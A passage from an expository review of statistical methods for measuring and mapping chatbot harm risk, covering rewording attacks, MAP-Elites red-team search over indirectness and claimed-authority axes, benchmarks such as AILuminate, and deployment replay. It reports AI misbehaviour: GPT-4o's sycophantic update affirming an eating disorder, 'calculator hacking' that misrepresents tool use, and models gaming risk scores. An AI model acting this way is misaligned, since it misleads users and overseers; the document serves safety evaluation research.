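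Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error into several parts. One is noise from the random choice of test inputs. When the line is fitted to only the ten highest scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Another part arises when the true relationship curves away from a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on the direction of the curve. Missing a rare, dangerous kind of input always makes the forecast too low.

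They also tested the forecast on 85,601 real user messages flagged as toxic by the moderation data in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the actual highest risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models weren't consistently easier to predict.

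These results are deliberately severe because each test had only 44 messages and the factors come from the worst deployment size for each model. In a separate analysis of WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum used larger tests and a similar score for harmful words. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Larger tests therefore don't reliably remove the error, and its direction can change.

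Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast fits it better. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no such leaks when they sampled longer replies, but an analyst would need to repeat this check for any other model.

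Angell and colleagues avoid the straight-line assumption by using the test results directly. If F(τ) is the share of test inputs with a query risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F from 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, and its predictions for the other 70 percent were accurate. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and they split it at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts. This makes prediction much easier than it would be for new requests. Keeping all versions of a request in the same part would be a fairer test. This approach also can't predict risks higher than any in the test, because F(τ) is then 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero.

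An analyst can check either forecast by holding back part of the test set and predicting its highest risks from the rest. This can reveal noise and curvature, but not whether the whole test set lacks some kind of input. If a search policy finds natural-looking inputs with query risks far above the forecast, the test set is probably missing a kind of input. The analyst then needs to find out how often real users send such inputs, and add enough of them to the test set to measure their risk separately.

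## Finding which features of the input matter and drawing the map

Estimates of query risk show how dangerous particular inputs are but not why. To find out why, an analyst changes the input in a known way and measures the risk again. The simplest change is to edit one message, and the analyst should decide in advance whether the edit ought to matter.

### Edits that should and should not change the reply

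Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, sorted edits by whether they change the meaning. A Should-Not-Change edit keeps the meaning, as when "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle". A Should-Change edit alters the meaning with very little new text, as when "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee". A model is over-sensitive if it reacts to mere rewording and over-stable if it ignores a change of meaning.

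Niu and Bansal tested small models trained on Ubuntu technical-support chats. They scored each reply by how well its technical verbs matched those in a human reply. One model scored 5.94 on the original messages and 4.25 after another program had paraphrased them, so it was over-sensitive to paraphrasing. When the first verb of every utterance was negated, the model scored 6.06, which was not a significant change from the original score. Niu and Bansal concluded that the model was ignoring negation.

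That conclusion is too strong, because the replies did change in ways the verb score didn't register. The paper also compares the meaning of replies before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means identical. Replies to negated messages scored 0.69, about the same as the 0.71 for messages with neighboring words swapped.

Their second task gives better evidence of over-stability. Two bots each hold a private database and chat to find the one entry that both contain. They succeeded 94 percent of the time with normal messages. When the researchers replaced every word except entity names with random words, the success rate was 95 percent.

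To make the Ubuntu models notice changes of meaning, Niu and Bansal added a penalty during training:

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

where t is the human reply, s the original message, a the altered message and M a margin of 0.1. The penalty disappears only when the reply is at least 1.1 times as probable after the original message as after the altered one. With this training, the score on negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01, as it should if the model notices the "not".

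For harmful replies, over-sensitivity means that query risk jumps when a user words the same request differently. Over-stability, where the model gives the same reply even though the input has changed in a way that matters, can be just as dangerous. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller needs a different reply once the user has mentioned wanting to die.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for over-stability with 300 pairs of situations that differ in only one fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. When asked to judge the action, GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the six models tested, said to block it in 59.4 percent of unsafe cases and 0.6 percent of safe ones. When asked to continue the task instead, it took the action in 98.3 percent of unsafe cases and 100 percent of safe ones. The model often identified the unsafe action when asked,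 but almost never avoided it during the task. These figures are for agents choosing actions, so they don't apply to chat replies, but a chatbot that answers safety questions well could have the same gap between its judgments and its behavior.

Models also remain over-sensitive to small edits in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity in 50 open models. Larger models were less sensitive, as were models with supervised fine-tuning or with worked examples in the prompt. The measure tracks how parts of the input combine inside the model, which can change even when the output does not, so a low value does not guarantee that the query risk is stable.

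### Rewording a harmful request

Angell and colleagues measured over-sensitivity in terms of query risk. They had another chatbot, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests (it refused to reword four others) and estimated the risk of every version by importance sampling. The table compares the estimated risk of one request, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, with that of its most dangerous rewording.

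| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The worst rewording for Phi-4 and Qwen was "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" It contains no trick, and a user could easily have typed it to begin with.

Angell and colleagues confirmed that the effect is not a product of the estimation method by drawing 100 plain samples for each of 100 requests. When the worst rewording replaced the original wording, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

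These figures compare the original wording with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Even if the original were no safer than the others on average, at least one of the 25 would be riskier 25 times out of 26. The results are good evidence that risk varies greatly between wordings, but not that rewording a request usually raises its risk. Comparing the original with a randomly chosen rewording would test that.

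Some rewordings also changed the meaning slightly. In one original request, the user wants to dispute a credit card charge to "trick" a store into giving a refund. The rewording leaves out the trick, so a more helpful reply may be appropriate. In another, the user asks how to starve a dog gradually and hide it, and the rewording drops the question about hiding it. Human checks can catch such cases. Chen and colleagues had two annotators examine 120 of their pairs, and both agreed that 105 passed all five validity checks.

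The judge reads the request along with the reply, so its score may also depend on how the request is worded. Scoring every reply a second time next to the original wording would reveal this.

Phi-4's risk of 5 in a trillion was for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Plain sampling can't check a risk that small. The worst rewording raised it to 0.0015, about 300 million times as high. The risks under the worst rewordings are much easier to check, and they are enough to show that rewording a request can take it from no harmful replies in thousands of tries to one in five.

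### Two features at once

Rewording shows that the input matters, but not which of its features is responsible. To find out, the analyst has to define features and vary them deliberately. For example, the analyst might vary two yes-or-no features: whether the user frames the request as fiction (F) and whether the user has said they are in distress (V). Suppose the query risks are as follows.

| | No stated distress | Stated distress |
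|---|---|---|
| Not fiction | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fiction | 0.01 | 0.41 |

A tester who starts with a calm, factual conversation and adds only fictional framing sees no change in risk. Adding only distress raises the risk to 0.05. If the tester assumes the two effects are additive, they will predict a risk of 0.05 for a distressed user who asks for a story, about an eighth of the true value.

A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. The interaction is the difference between the effect of fiction with distress and its effect without:

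(0.41 − 0.05) − (0.01 − 0.01) = 0.36.

Sobol indices express the same information as shares of the variance. If all four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 0.12 and the variance is

[(0.01 − 0.12)² + (0.01 − 0.12)² + (0.05 − 0.12)² + (0.41 − 0.12)²] / 4 = 0.0283.

The first-order index of a feature is

S = Var(E[r | feature]) / Var(r).

The analyst averages the risk at each value of a feature, finds the variance of those averages and divides it by the total variance of the risk. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022) explain this ratio in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* as the fraction by which the total variance would fall, on average, if the analyst held that feature constant.

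| Source of variation | Averages | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.03 without, 0.21 with | 0.0081 | 29% |
| Distress | 0.01 without, 0.23 with | 0.0121 | 43% |
| Interaction | What remains | 0.0081 | 29% |

The total-effect index adds a feature's interactions to its own share, which gives 57 percent for fiction and 71 percent for distress. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because the interaction counts toward both. A large gap between a feature's two indices means its effect depends on other features, but the gap doesn't show which ones.

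As in any global analysis, the shares depend on how common each feature is. If only 1 percent of conversations mention distress, fiction's first-order share falls from 29 to 0.4 percent. The shares also depend on the scale used to measure risk. If all four combinations are equally common again but we analyze the logarithm of the risk, distress accounts for 76 percent, and fiction and the interaction account for 12 percent each.

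Sobol indices also rely on the features being independent, but people in distress may be more or less likely than others to ask for a story. An experimenter can make the features independent by testing equal numbers of every combination, but the indices then describe the experiment rather than ordinary use. An analyst should therefore also publish the risk for each of the four combinations. These risks stay the same when the mix of users changes, as long as the conversations within each combination stay similar.

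### From two features to many

The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten features, the variance has 1,023 separate terms, 45 of which are interactions between two features. Analysts therefore usually estimate only the first-order and total-effect indices. One standard formula for the total effect is

T ≈ Σ [r(aᵢ) − r(aᵢ′)]² / (2N · Var(r)),

where a₁, …, a_N are randomly chosen inputs and aᵢ′ is the same input as aᵢ with one feature redrawn at random. For k features this takes N(k + 1) values of r. Eight features and 1,000 starting inputs would require 9,000 estimates of query risk, or 900,000 replies at 100 replies each.

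Using too few replies per input can make features that have no effect look important. If the analyst estimates each input's risk r from n replies, chance adds about E[r(1 − r)]/n to both the variance and the numerator of every total-effect index. In the fiction and distress example, a feature with no effect would appear to have a total effect of 73 percent with one reply per input, and about 3 percent with 100.

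The computation required rules out treating every token as a feature. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used up to 65,536 sample points to get clear Sobol indices for a tiny network with eight inputs. They found the method practically impossible to apply to larger image networks, where every pixel is an input. For a dialogue model, the analyst has to describe inputs with a small number of features, and the analysis doesn't measure the effect of any feature left out.

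Testing a small sample of a large design can show which features matter. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied how the form of a political questionnaire affects language models' answers. They varied eight features, including the language, the wording of the instructions and the order of the options, which allowed 134,400 combinations. They tested 300, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample so that each value of a feature appears about as often as intended. For example, each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times. Instruction wording, language and answer format all considerably influenced a model's measured politics.

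Such a sample measures the separate effect of each feature well but can miss interactions, as Debevc and colleagues acknowledge. There are 280 combinations of language, instruction wording and answer format alone, so each appears only about once among the 300. If harmful replies depended on one combination, the experiment would have only about one chance to find it. A small full factorial is a better way to test a suspected interaction.

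### Experiments that vary several features

Early studies of chatbots mostly changed one feature at a time. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined task type, language, reply length, temperature, model version and the role that the system prompt assigned. They scored replies with the toxicity classifier Perspective. In a set of 52,002 prompts and replies, creative writing had an average toxicity of 0.036, compared with 0.023 for requests for information. Temperature had no clear effect, but asking for 500-word replies to 20 requests for insults lowered the average from 0.478 to 0.382.

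They also warned users that ChatGPT was more toxic in German and Portuguese. For the 20 requests for insults, the average toxicity score was 0.602 for the German replies and 0.406 for the English ones. After the researchers put both sets through translation into English, the averages were 0.395 and 0.387. Translation may soften insults, but the classifier may also score German text higher.

For system roles, Zhang and colleagues did cross two features. The table gives average toxicity.

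| System role | Ten random prompts | Requests for insults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.543 |
| Five roles chosen for toxic replies | 0.192 | 0.503 |

The toxic roles raised toxicity on ordinary prompts but slightly lowered it on requests for insults. With so few prompts this may be chance, but a study that tried the roles on only one kind of prompt would have found only the increase or only the decrease.

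A larger factorial experiment, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 patient cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, one for every combination of four two-valued features. Among true emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough 52 percent of the time. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7, while race and gender had no significant effect. Multiplying the odds by 11.7 would raise a 10 percent chance to about 57 percent.

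The experiment collected 960 replies, one for each version of each case. That is enough to estimate a feature's average effect across the 60 cases, but not the query risk of any single version.

The test format may have been an important feature. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the experiment forced a choice from A to D and prevented clarifying questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, both in that exam style and as ordinary patient messages, and found that the failure rate depended heavily on the output format. The original experiment could not have detected this because it used the same format throughout.

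*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found an interaction much like the one between fiction and distress. The researchers put the same eight harmful answers into a model's input, either as examples of the assistant's own replies or as documents by someone else, and then asked 64 other questions. The rate of harmful answers differed by 30 to 32 percentage points between the two. A further factorial experiment varied the harmful content and the cues to continue in the same way separately, and found that harmful content was necessary but not sufficient for the effect. A filter that only looked for harmful text would therefore flag many inputs that don't cause harm.

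Chen and colleagues used a 2×2 design to find out why their models reacted more to a safety fact in some tests than in others. They varied whether the prompt presented the choice as a safety checkpoint or as a natural continuation of the task, and whether the model had any options besides taking the action or stopping. The checkpoint wording increased the reaction to the safety fact in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points. The effect of the available choices, and its interaction with the wording, differed between models in size and direction, so no single correction could convert results from one test format to another.

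### Filling a grid with MAP-Elites

Factorial designs need features with a few fixed values. The analyst can divide features that vary by degree into intervals and draw a grid. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary computing, searches for the highest-scoring example in each cell.

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used it to map harmful replies. One axis is how indirect the request is, from a plain question to an elaborate metaphor. The other is how much authority the user claims, from none to that of an administrator. Dividing each axis into 25 intervals gives 625 cells. The algorithm starts with 100 prompts and then repeats these steps 15,000 times:

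1. It picks a stored prompt at random and changes it. Half the time it moves the prompt along one of the axes, and otherwise it rewords it, replaces names, adds an adversarial ending or mixes it with another prompt.
2. A language model rates the new prompt on both axes, which determines its cell.
3. The target model replies, and two judge models score the reply in ten categories of harm. The highest score becomes the prompt's score.
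4. If the cell is empty or its current prompt has a lower score, the new prompt takes the cell.

Munshi and colleagues count a cell as failing if its score is above 0.5.

| Model | Cells filled | Failing cells | Average score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.47 |

The search fills more of the map than random prompting, which filled only 5 percent of the cells for Llama-3-8B. Munshi and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B as vulnerable almost everywhere, GPT-OSS-20B as having scattered weak regions, and GPT-5-Mini as having a ceiling that no attack could exceed.

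### Reading the grid

The color of a cell reflects the worst prompt found there, not a typical one. For Llama-3-8B, the search tried an average of about 38 prompts per filled cell and sent each to the model once. If every prompt had only a 5 percent chance of a harmful reply, about 86 percent of cells with 38 tries would still record at least one failure. The typical prompt could therefore be much less risky than the average score of 0.93 suggests. A high score that occurred by chance also stays on the map until a higher one replaces it, so the stored prompts need to be sent to the model again.

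An empty cell on the map isn't necessarily safe, because the search may not have reached it. Munshi and colleagues describe part of the GPT-OSS-20B map as "largely unexplored or safe", but these are very different conditions. Another attack method, PAIR, filled 395 cells of the same grid, so MAP-Elites missed at least 168 cells that another search could reach. PAIR found only half as many failing cells as MAP-Elites, which confirms that the map depends on the search as well as the model.

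Some empty cells may be the safest ones, because the study's settings require a minimum score of 0.05 to fill an empty cell. This appears to mean that the algorithm discards a prompt if the reply is completely safe. If so, the 64 percent failure rate for filled GPT-OSS-20B cells is higher than the rate for all the cells the search tried, because it leaves out the safest ones.

The scoring rule may also explain why GPT-5-Mini's score never exceeded 0.50 under any attack method. The settings give equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and to their probabilities. If neither judge ever voted "unsafe", the votes would add nothing and the score could not rise above 0.50. The result is still favourable to GPT-5-Mini, since it suggests that none of the 15,000 attempts produced a reply that the judges called unsafe.

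The placement of prompts on the axes raises a similar problem. Each interval is 0.04 wide. If the language model that rates the prompts tends to give scores in multiples of 0.05, few prompts will fall in the intervals from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80. Munshi and colleagues report narrow bands of low scores for Llama-3-8B at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and suggest that Llama-3-8B recognizes authority at discrete thresholds. The bands are close enough to the gaps that rounding is a serious alternative explanation. Rating the same prompts with a second model, or using intervals 0.05 wide, would help to test this explanation.

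Chance can produce apparent ridges and valleys too. GPT-OSS-20B's map is a patchwork of failing and safe cells, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as a rough landscape where small changes flip the model's behavior. Coloring each filled cell at random with a 64 percent chance of failure would also produce a patchwork. They report no repeated runs for the three main maps, but they ran a smaller search three times on each of five other models. The number of failing cells was 146 for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77, and 128 for Llama 4 Maverick, with a standard deviation of 84. It varied much less for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 95 failing cells with a standard deviation of 1.7.

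Munshi and colleagues also claim that no continuous defense can eliminate the failing regions. They tested three filters that screen or rewrite prompts before passing them to Llama-3-8B. The strongest, which rewrites prompts according to safety principles, lowered the share of filled cells that failed only from 93.9 to 91.5 percent. But the share of cells filled dropped from 63.0 to 18.7 percent, so the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107, and only 27 percent of the original failing cells remained.

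Their mathematical argument adds little in this case. It gives a lower limit for the harm score after the defense,

0.5 − L · K · d,

where d is the prompt's distance from the nearest safe prompt, L measures how steeply the score changes and K how far the defense can stretch distances. With their estimates of 6.75 for L and 13.14 for K, the limit is below zero once d exceeds 0.006. If d is a distance on the grid, that is less than a sixth of the width of a cell. No score can be negative, so finding no violations of the limit is not evidence for the claim.

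### Finding the edge of the acceptable region

MAP-Elites searches for the worst prompt in each cell. An analyst looking for the edge of the acceptable region should instead concentrate on inputs whose query risk is close to the threshold t. The analyst can't measure every possible input, so they fit a predictor, a statistical model that estimates the risk of an untested input from its features.

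*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a related task. Its researchers took 11,469 questions, generated several rewordings of each and recorded whether language models answered them correctly. The task is to predict from a prompt alone whether the model will succeed. The same setup could predict harmful replies, but a single yes-or-no label per wording would be too crude for a risk of 1 in 1,000. If k of n replies to an input were harmful, the predictor should instead maximize

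Σ [k log r̂(x) + (n − k) log(1 − r̂(x))],

where r̂(x) is the predicted risk and the sum runs over the tested inputs. An input with 10,000 replies then counts for more than one with 10.

The predictor can also help choose the next input to test. Suppose it gives each input a predicted log-risk μ and a standard error σ. A common rule in engineering is to test the input with the highest value of

1.96σ − |μ − log t|.

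The value is high when the prediction is uncertain or close to the threshold. The table uses base-10 logarithms and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, so log t is −3.

| Input | Predicted log-risk | Standard error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly unacceptable | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.41 |
| Close to the threshold | −3.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Poorly understood | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.46 |

The analyst would test the poorly understood input next, even though its predicted risk is further from the threshold than the second input's. After each test, the analyst refits the predictor and recalculates the values.

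The boundary will always be somewhat uncertain. Showing that an input with a risk of 0.0011 is above a threshold of 0.001 would take more than 400,000 plain samples, and the distinction hardly matters in practice, so it is more sensible to sort inputs into acceptable, unacceptable and undecided. None of the mapping studies above tested this approach on harmful replies, and the rewording results suggest that it will be difficult. If changing two or three words can multiply the risk by 100,000, a predictor based on topic and tone will often be wrong.

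### Choosing axes and testing the map

The rewording results also show that the two axes in *Manifold of Failure* leave out something that affects risk. The request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and its worst rewording are both direct questions from a user who claims no authority, so they belong in the same corner of the grid. Yet Phi-4's estimated risk for the two differed by a factor of about 200,000.

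Good axes come from knowledge of how the harm arises. In their study of mental health conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities from clinical research with six aims a user might have, such as seeking validation for a harmful belief or playing down symptoms, to get 30 kinds of user. A developer can act on a finding that one of these combinations is dangerous. Failures from an earlier search can also suggest axes, as long as the analyst tests those axes on new inputs.

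An axis should also be something that people can rate consistently and that an analyst can change without changing much else. Longer prompts, for example, often contain more detail about the harm, so length is a poor axis unless the analyst holds the detail constant.

Features of the service belong on the list too. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compared five chatbots' replies through the public app and through the programming interface that developers use. Claude directly answered a very high-risk question about firearms in all 100 tries through the programming interface and in none through the app. For Grok, the figures were 100 percent and 16 percent. Researchers usually test through the programming interface because it is easier to automate, so their maps could be badly wrong about the app.

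To make the cells comparable, the analyst should choose prompts for each one by a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the model's replies. With a five-by-five grid, 20 requests per cell and 200 replies per request, this takes 100,000 replies. A 625-cell grid sampled the same way would take 2.5 million. It is better to start with a coarse map whose cells are reliable than with a fine one that has only one reply per cell. Each cell should show the median risk, the highest risk and the number of prompts and replies, and untested cells should have their own color.

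The spread within cells shows how much variation in log-risk the axes don't explain. If W is the average variance of log-risk within cells and V is the variance across all inputs, the axes explain a share 1 − W/V of the variance, which is their combined Sobol index. When this share is small, a cell's average poorly predicts the log-risk of any particular prompt in it.

The final test of the map is to predict the risk of requests that were not used, in any wording, to make it. The analyst places each new request on the grid, predicts its risk from its cell and compares the prediction with fresh replies from the model. The predictions should be more accurate than giving every request the same average risk. Leaving out an entire topic or language when making the map is a harder test. The most useful new requests come from people who have never seen the map, because they will think of requests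 that its designers did not.

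## How a map differs from a benchmark score

Developers usually report a model's safety as a benchmark score. Testers send the model a fixed set of prompts, collect one or a few replies to each, have a judge label the replies and publish the share that the judge flags. The score is an average over the chosen prompts, whereas a map gives separate query risks for different regions of the input space.

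### From RealToxicityPrompts to AILuminate

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half, had language models continue the first half 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective. One of the two published measures was the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, this share was 87 percent for the toxic prompts and 50 percent for the non-toxic ones.

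If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, a 2.7 percent chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce the 50 percent figure, so it does not mean that half of the continuations were toxic. False positives also add up across continuations, and a rate of 2 percent would make about 40 percent of perfectly safe prompts count as failures. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's continuations themselves and agreed with Perspective 80 percent of the time.

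All five unmodified models in the study produced highly toxic text at least once for each of the same 1,225 prompts. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some innocent-looking ones contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of". This finding is closer to a map than the scores are because it links failures to a feature of the input.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, still in use, from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. The official English test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, privacy violations, and suicide and self-harm. Some prompts imitate a user who asks directly, and others add a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. It also doesn't disclose the details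 of the judge, which combines the verdicts of several language models.

The grade depends on the share of replies the judge flags. For most grades, MLCommons compares this share with a reference score. It takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
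| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score |

Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the judge to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so it flags many safe ones. They argue that the comparison with the reference score greatly reduces the effect of these errors on grades, because the judge makes the same kind of error on the reference models.

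Comparing a model with the reference model removes only part of the judge's error. Suppose the reference model gives harmful replies 1 percent of the time and another model 5 percent, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 2 percent of safe replies. The measured rates are about 3.0 and 6.9 percent. The second model would be rated Poor on the true ratio of 5, but is rated Fair on the measured ratio of 2.3. Even a perfectly safe model could not be rated Excellent, because this judge would still flag 2 percent of its replies.

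MLCommons now publishes results in English and French, but its safety benchmark still tests only single messages. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get many more unsafe replies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned ratings of Good or Very Good in standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

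Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment by the company PRISM Eval in which optimizing attack prompts raised their success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one model were often less effective against others, so a fixed set of attacks may be a harder test for some models than for others.

The table compares a typical benchmark with a map of the kind described in the previous section.

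| | Benchmark score | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How often does the model fail on these prompts? | Which kinds of input lead to failures, and how often? |
| Choice of inputs | Fixed list | Planned grid or factorial design, often with inputs from a search |
| Adaptation to the model | None | Earlier results can guide later tests |
| Replies per input | Usually one or a few | Often hundreds, and more for rare harms |
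| Output | One score or grade, sometimes one per category | Query risks by region, with untested regions marked |
| Cost | 12,000 replies for AILuminate's official prompts, at one each | 100,000 replies for the five-by-five grid in the previous section |
| Comparability between models | Good if prompts, judge and settings stay the same | Poor if a separate search chose the inputs for each model |
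| Typical error | The prompts leave out the inputs that cause failures | Flaws in the search, axes or judge look like features of the model |

### Two calculations

If a model replies safely to n prompts drawn independently from the input distribution, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful replies is about 3/n, the same as for n safe replies to one input. A model that passes 300 such prompts may therefore still fail about 1 percent of the time, since (1 − 0.01)^300 is about 0.05. At that rate it would give about 10,000 harmful replies in a million queries.

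The limit rises if the prompts resemble one another. In the worst case, ten near-copies of each of 30 prompts provide no more information than the 30 originals, so the limit is 9.5 percent. A judge that misses half of all harmful replies roughly doubles the limit. Even a perfect result on all 12,000 AILuminate prompts would be consistent with up to about 250 failures in a million similar queries, and real users may send very different queries.

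An average also can't show whether a model is equally risky on every input or always fails on a few, but resampling can. Suppose Model A has a query risk of 1 percent on every prompt, while Model B always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. A tester who sends each model 10,000 prompts once gets about 100 harmful replies from both. If the tester then sends each failed prompt 20 more times to the model that failed on it, Model A gives harmful replies about 1 percent of the time and Model B does so every time.

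| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies in the first round | About 100 of 10,000 | About 100 of 10,000 |
| Harmful replies in the second round | About 20 of 2,000 | All 2,000 |
| Prompts that fail again at least once | About 18 of 100 | All 100 |

The second round takes a fifth as much work as the first and clearly distinguishes the models. Blocking the 100 failed prompts would remove all of Model B's failures on this set of prompts but only about 1 percent of Model A's. Resampling can even change which of two models looks safer, as the results for 10,000 replies per request showed.

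Averages can also hide differences between topics. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic reports finding it in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Separate scores for each category, which AILuminate also provides, can reveal such differences if the categories match the kinds of input on which the model fails.

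### What benchmarks do better

Benchmarks take little enough compute to run on every new version of a model, and other laboratories can repeat them. When two models answer the same prompts and the same judge scores them, neither model gets easier prompts. Benchmarks are therefore good for detecting whether an update has made a model worse at something the prompts cover.

Maps are harder to compare than benchmark scores. If a search finds twice as many failing regions in one model as in another, the first model may be less safe, or the search may simply have worked better on it. In *Manifold of Failure*, the number of failing cells for the same model varied widely between repeated searches. The choice of axes also affects the number of regions, because the same failures could form one large region on one pair of axes and many small ones on another.

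An analyst can combine the two methods by turning the inputs that caused failures in a search into a fixed test for all the models. If the search targeted only one model, the test will be biased against that model, because the search selected inputs on which it fails. A fairer test would include equal numbers of inputs from searches against every model, and each model would have to generate new replies to all of them.

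### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at about 500 million a week. Bloomberg reported one case, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

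OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run on stored datasets before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it launched the update because users had responded well. Two days after the release was complete, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

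The A/B test may have been a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and it uses the same kind of rating to evaluate A/B tests. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the training and the test would favor it. OpenAI also says that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. Testing changes one at a time misses such interactions.

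A map of requests for dangerous information would not have shown the sycophancy either. To find it, OpenAI would have needed both a standard that counted sycophancy as harmful and test conversations in which users wanted approval for bad ideas. The expert testers' doubts were a good reason to build that test before the launch.

### Testing on real conversations

Developers can guess less about what users will ask by replaying what users have already asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Software first removes identifying information from conversations with an earlier model. The researchers then pick random user messages, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing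 forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the same judge measures the actual rate among users.

Williams and colleagues compared this method with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the actual rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. The existing test was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several model releases.

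The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with a web browser tool but presents it as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real service, and they expect to reduce those differences.

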